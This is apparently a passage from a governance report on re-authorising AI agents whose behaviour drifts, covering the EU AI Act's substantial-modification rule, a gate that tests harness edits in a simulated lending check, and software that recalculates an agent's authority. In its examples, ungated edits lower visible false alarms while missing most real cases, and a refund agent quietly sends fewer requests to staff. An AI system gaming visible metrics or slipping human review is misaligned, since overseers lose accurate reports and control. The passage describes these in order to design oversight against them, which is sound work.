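The EU AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, explains that Article 43(4) applies this rule to systems that keep learning. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical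 documentation.

Whether an agent has been substantially modified depends on how it changes. The Act treats a bank's lending agent as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that such an agent can choose among documented tools, or look up documents while it works, without being substantially modified, as long as the provider tested and assessed that behaviour. If the agent updates its weights from loan results and the provider didn't plan for this, the change may well be a substantial modification.

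The hardest case is an agent whose behaviour drifts without anyone planning it, as it combines its tools in new ways or accumulates memory. EU product law assumes that a change happens at a particular moment, such as the release of an update. When an agent's behaviour shifts a little every day, there is no release to assess. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

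They conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts untraceably can't currently satisfy the Act's requirements. A provider that can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the assessment can't show that the agent is still accurate, or that people can oversee it effectively. The Act's high-risk duties have since been postponed, so such an agent is not yet unlawful, but providers of lending systems have only a year to fix the problem.

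The argument is convincing, though it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of an agent's tools, memory and rules, monitoring its behaviour against the original assessment, and setting thresholds that trigger a reassessment. The provider needs those copies to run an old application through both the old and the current agent, and so distinguish a real shift from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers.

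After tracing a change, the bank still has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the lending agent's approval rate rises from 60% to 73% because it takes more risk with small loans. The agent may remain accurate and well supervised, and its purpose is still to assess credit. The provider could reasonably decide that no substantial modification has occurred, but the bank's credit committee would want a say. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that the Act permits many changes that affect how much users should rely on a system.

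### A credit agent with a fixed set of changes

Akhtyamov proposes keeping the language model's weights fixed and allowing changes only to the harness, meaning the instructions, tool use and small components around the model. Each change is then an edit that a person can read, test and reverse.

Every proposed edit has to pass a gate, which is a program that tests it on past cases. The gate admits an edit only if it meets two conditions:

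- It reduces the type of error it is meant to fix by more than chance would explain.
- It turns no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

The gate writes each decision to a log that nobody can alter without detection, and does so before the edit takes effect.

Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulated lending check that flags cases for review. The original rule flagged a case if a name matched certain records and the person held at least 25% of a company. Partway through, the rule changed. Depending on the run, the ownership threshold rose, fewer kinds of match counted, or the software had to trace ownership through a chain of companies. The software then searched for edits that would adapt the check to the new rule.

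Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. The software therefore received feedback on nearly all of its false alarms but very few of the cases it missed. Similarly, the refund agent receives feedback mostly from customers it refused.

| Result across 90 runs | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 550 |
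| Admitted edits that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

Without the gate, the software accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. In one set of runs, the update would have looked successful to anyone tracking only false alarms, which fell as low as they would have under a perfect update, but the check missed an average of 80% of the cases it should have flagged.

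The gate prevented this, for example, when the software proposed to stop counting formal designations, one of the kinds of match that could lead to a flag. On past cases, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added only four. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) into wrong ones, so the gate rejected it.

The gate also needs a person to define what is correct. When Akhtyamov left the past cases marked under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were the exact fix. Someone in the compliance department has to write the new rule before the software can search for a way to apply it. This division of authority is sensible because people still decide what to flag.

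The gate can also be too strict. In the hardest version of the ownership change, it rejected the correct fix 24 times, and five of ten runs never recovered. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% solved this without letting through any harmful edits.

These results are good evidence about the gate but not about AI agents in general. The simulation used no language model, either as the agent or to propose edits, and the correct fix was always among the available options. A real agent that wrote its own instructions could propose far stranger edits, and its supplier could replace the underlying model without changing the harness. The absence of harmful edits is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the separate cases came from the same history as the ones the gate used. The comparison with the ungated runs is more informative.

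### Deriving authority afresh after a change

The gate decides whether a change may take effect, but the change may also mean that the agent should have more or less authority. Shajari's design recalculates the authority itself. The organisation first sets a ceiling, the most the agent could ever be allowed to do. Within that ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on the evidence that still applies:

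*change → evidence that still applies → claims it supports → current authority, up to the ceiling*

Valid evidence can stop applying when the system changes. Suppose the retailer's ceiling is £200 a refund, and a trial of 300 cases justified letting the agent use the full amount. If the supplier then replaces the underlying model, that trial no longer applies. The retailer's policy might cut the agent's limit to £50 until staff have run another trial, then restore it if the results are good. If the retailer only moved the agent to a faster server, the limit would stay at £200 because nothing the trial depended on would have changed.

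An agent's authority can change even if the agent doesn't. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in normal markets. If markets are severely disrupted, those tests no longer support letting it trade alone, so its authority might shrink to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations.

The design also handles actions already under way. Each change in authority gets a new version number. Suppose the agent gets clearance for a £150 refund under version 41, and the limit falls to £50 before the payment goes through. The payment system rejects the refund because the current version is now 42. Without this check, hundreds of queued payments could go out under a limit that no longer applies.

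Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored changes that didn't matter, and rejected out-of-date actions. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but it covered only one program and one field.

The design also depends on software detecting relevant changes. A new model is easy to detect, but the retailer would still need the alarm measured from the authorised baseline for the software to act on an approval rate that rises half a point a week. Shajari's design can widen authority as well as narrow it. The retailer should probably let software only narrow it, because a mistaken cut wastes some staff time, while a mistaken increase could lose a great deal of money.

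### A procedure for re-authorisation

These approaches can be combined into a procedure that an ordinary company could follow. It starts when someone plans a change, an alarm sounds or the grant expires.

1. **Classify the change.** Staff check whether the change is on the list of permitted changes, and whether it affects which decisions the agent makes, how much it pays or which cases it passes to people. If it does any of the latter, it is an authority-altering change.
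2. **Retest the agent.** Staff run the old and new versions on the same past requests and examine the differences. If the change brings new kinds of requests, they also need a new trial.
3. **Decide what happens to the authority.** The retailer keeps, narrows, widens or suspends it, and records the reasons and the new baseline.

The comparison in the second step also helps with the first, because a change that looks minor may have large effects. Suppose staff run both versions of the refund agent on 1,000 past requests. The new version pays 55 that the old one refused and refuses 15 that the old one paid. The approval rate has risen by four points, and staff need to examine only 70 requests to find out why. That takes three and a half hours and costs £140, compared with 50 hours for the whole set.

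Staff should also run the old version twice, because a language model may not give the same answer each time. If the two runs differ on 60 requests, a difference of 70 between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the update changed anything. The comparison is also less reliable for an agent that asks customers questions, since past customers can't answer new questions.

The table applies the procedure to changes that the retailer has faced or might face:

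| Change | What staff find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planned monthly retraining | Errors and approval rate stay within the agreed range | Keep |
| Approval rate 2.5 points above the baseline | Many of the extra refunds went to customers who didn't qualify | Narrow: lower the limit until developers fix the fault |
| Agent passes 2% of requests to staff, down from 10% | It settles 160 more suspicious requests a day | Narrow: send those requests back to staff |
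| New store-credit tool | The tool allows a kind of decision that nobody has tested | Keep for refunds, with the tool disconnected |
| Successful trial on opened goods | The upper estimate of the error rate is below the break-even rate | Widen: add opened goods to the grant |
| Supplier replaces the model without notice | No test results apply to the new model | Suspend until staff have tested it |

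The customer service manager, who owns the grant, can narrow or suspend the agent's authority herself. She needs the finance director's approval to widen it, or to renew it after a change that ended the grant. If the retailer has saved the previous version, it can use that version while the tests run. Otherwise staff have to take over the requests.

Companies might eventually need approval from an outside body too. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes giving high-risk systems digital certificates that expire after a set time. The issuer could also suspend or revoke a certificate after drift or a serious incident. This would be excessive for a system that handles refunds, but might suit one used in a hospital or a power grid.

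### Learning that nobody can list in advance

A system that learns freely may change in ways nobody thought to list. The FDA's patient monitor gained an ability its maker hadn't planned for, and an agent that writes its own notes could gain one every week. Akhtyamov accepts that a system with a fixed list of permitted edits can't learn anything those edits can't express.

The retailer can avoid much of this problem by limiting results instead of listing methods. It might let the agent learn anything from past cases, as long as its approval rate stays within 2 points of the baseline, it still passes enough requests to staff and it makes no new kinds of payment. These limits would catch the rising approval rate whatever its cause.

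But alarms catch only changes in what someone measures. The agent could pay 100 more false claims a day and refuse 100 more honest ones, and its approval rate would still be 60%. Random checks would soon reveal that, because they would find an extra error in every ten requests. If the agent made only ten more of each kind of error, the error rate would rise by one percentage point, and the checks might take weeks to show it. The expiry date in the grant helps because it forces a full retest even when no alarm has sounded.

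The objection is right where nobody can measure the results well. If the retailer let the agent judge which complaints deserved a personal apology, the retailer would have no error rate to monitor and no clear baseline. It could still freeze the agent's memory and instructions between reviews, or return the decision to staff. An organisation that can do neither has no good basis to claim that its original approval is still valid.

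### What constant review would cost

Re-authorisation could also cost so much that delegating the work no longer saves money. A full retest of 300 requests costs the retailer £600, at £2 each. The agent saves at most £4,000 a day in staff time, so seven retests a day, at £4,200, would cost more than it saves. If an agent wrote 20 notes a day and each required a retest, the retests would cost £12,000 a day.

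Reviews triggered by effects are far cheaper. In the example of the rising approval rate, the alarm would sound five times in 26 weeks even if the manager accepted every increase. Five retests would cost £3,000 and provide five chances to stop £1.2 million of extra payments. Most notes would never lead to a review because they would not noticeably change the agent's decisions.

Waiting for a person to approve a fix also prolongs the agent's mistakes. In one typical set of Akhtyamov's runs, a person who installed the correct update 2,000 cases after the rule changed allowed 295 more errors than an immediate perfect update would have, compared with 82 for the software with the gate. The 2,000-case delay was an assumption, and the person did better in the most difficult runs. Still, the retailer has good reason to let automated tests approve changes on its permitted list and save the finance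 director's time for changes that alter the agent's authority.

Frequent reviews are harder for a small business to justify. A shop with 50 requests a day saves at most £100 a day, or £700 a week, by delegating them, so a weekly £600 retest would leave it with at most £100 a week. It could instead freeze the agent's notes and model version for three months at a time, if its supplier allows that, and retest the agent before each update. Four retests a year would cost £2,400, compared with a maximum annual saving of £36,500.
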